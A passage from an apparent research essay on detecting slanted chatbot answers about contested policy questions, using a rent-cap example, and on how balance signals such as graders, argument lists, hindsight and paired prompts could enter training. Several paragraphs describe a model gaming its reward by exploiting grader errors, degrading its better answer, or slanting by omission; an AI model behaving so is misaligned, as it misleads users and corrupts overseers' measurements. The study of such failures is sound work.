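> The cap should be scrapped. Rents rose by 6% in the capped flats and by 19% elsewhere, so the cap has cost owners money. It also helps well-paid tenants as much as poor ones.

Neither answer mentions the fall in building or the sales, which are the main evidence for scrapping the cap in this example, so the person who asked for that case got a much weaker version of it. A grader comparing the two answers would still find little to object to, because they match in length, confidence and use of figures, and both leave out the opposing view.

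Suppose a model argues for keeping the cap in one answer and for scrapping it in the other, and the arguments in each answer have a combined strength of 4. The strongest available case would score 5 for keeping the cap and 9 for scrapping it. The test would show no difference between the answers, even though the model gave one user 80% of the available case and the other 44%.

An AI grader is likely to miss this omission if it was trained on much the same text about rent control as the chatbot. Human graders could miss it too, because omissions are generally hard to notice. Giving graders a list of the strongest arguments on each side would let them catch the omission of any argument on the list.

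Like a debate, a symmetry test can also miss omissions that favour neither side, such as the option of paying tenants a housing allowance.

### Using these signals in training

A developer could use these methods to improve raters' choices, or to lower the reward for slanted answers directly, as Shapira and colleagues propose for sycophancy. The two uses would have different drawbacks.

| Method | How it could enter training | Main cost or risk |
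|---|---|---|
| Critiques | Raters read them before choosing an answer | Raters may accept false criticisms, and answers may become longer to avoid them |
| List of arguments | Uneven coverage lowers the reward | Someone has to write and check a list for each question |
| Hindsight | Raters choose after seeing an outcome or missing evidence | Forecasts may be slanted, and evidence takes time to find |
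| Paired prompts | The reward depends on both answers | The model has to write two answers, and the test may punish honest differences in evidence |
| AI grader with a list of faults | Each fault lowers the reward | The model may learn to exploit the grader's mistakes |

The extra work for raters may be manageable because it would apply only to contested questions, which are probably a small share of preference data. If 5% of 100,000 comparisons involved contested questions, and a list added five minutes to each of those, raters would need about 420 more hours. Writing the lists would probably cost more than using them.

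Hindsight requires little change to the training itself. Liang and colleagues used it with both DPO and reinforcement learning, changing only what raters knew when they chose. But they simulated the raters during training, and using people would add the work of showing them the outcomes.

Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the quality of the answers to two paired prompts. Penalizing the difference, $|q_1-q_2|$, could teach the model to make its better answer worse. If the case for keeping the cap scores 8 and the case for scrapping it scores 5, lowering the first to 5 removes the penalty. A developer could instead reward both answers according to the lower score, $\min(q_1,q_2)$. The model could then raise its reward only by improving the weaker answer.

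Some developers already train for balance. Since early 2024, Anthropic has used reinforcement learning to reward Claude for answers that fit a set of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that "someone could neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". This could discourage openly partisan language, but an answer that omits the building figures might fit the trait just as well. Anthropic calls the process experimental and doesn't report scores for a version of Claude trained without these traits, so it is hard to tell how much the traits help.

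OpenAI similarly built its political-bias test for training as well as evaluation. If a developer uses the same grader for both, a better score could mean that the answers are more balanced or that the model has learned to produce slant the grader misses. To tell which, the developer would need a separate test with new questions, arguments from people outside the company and human raters whose judgements were not used in training.
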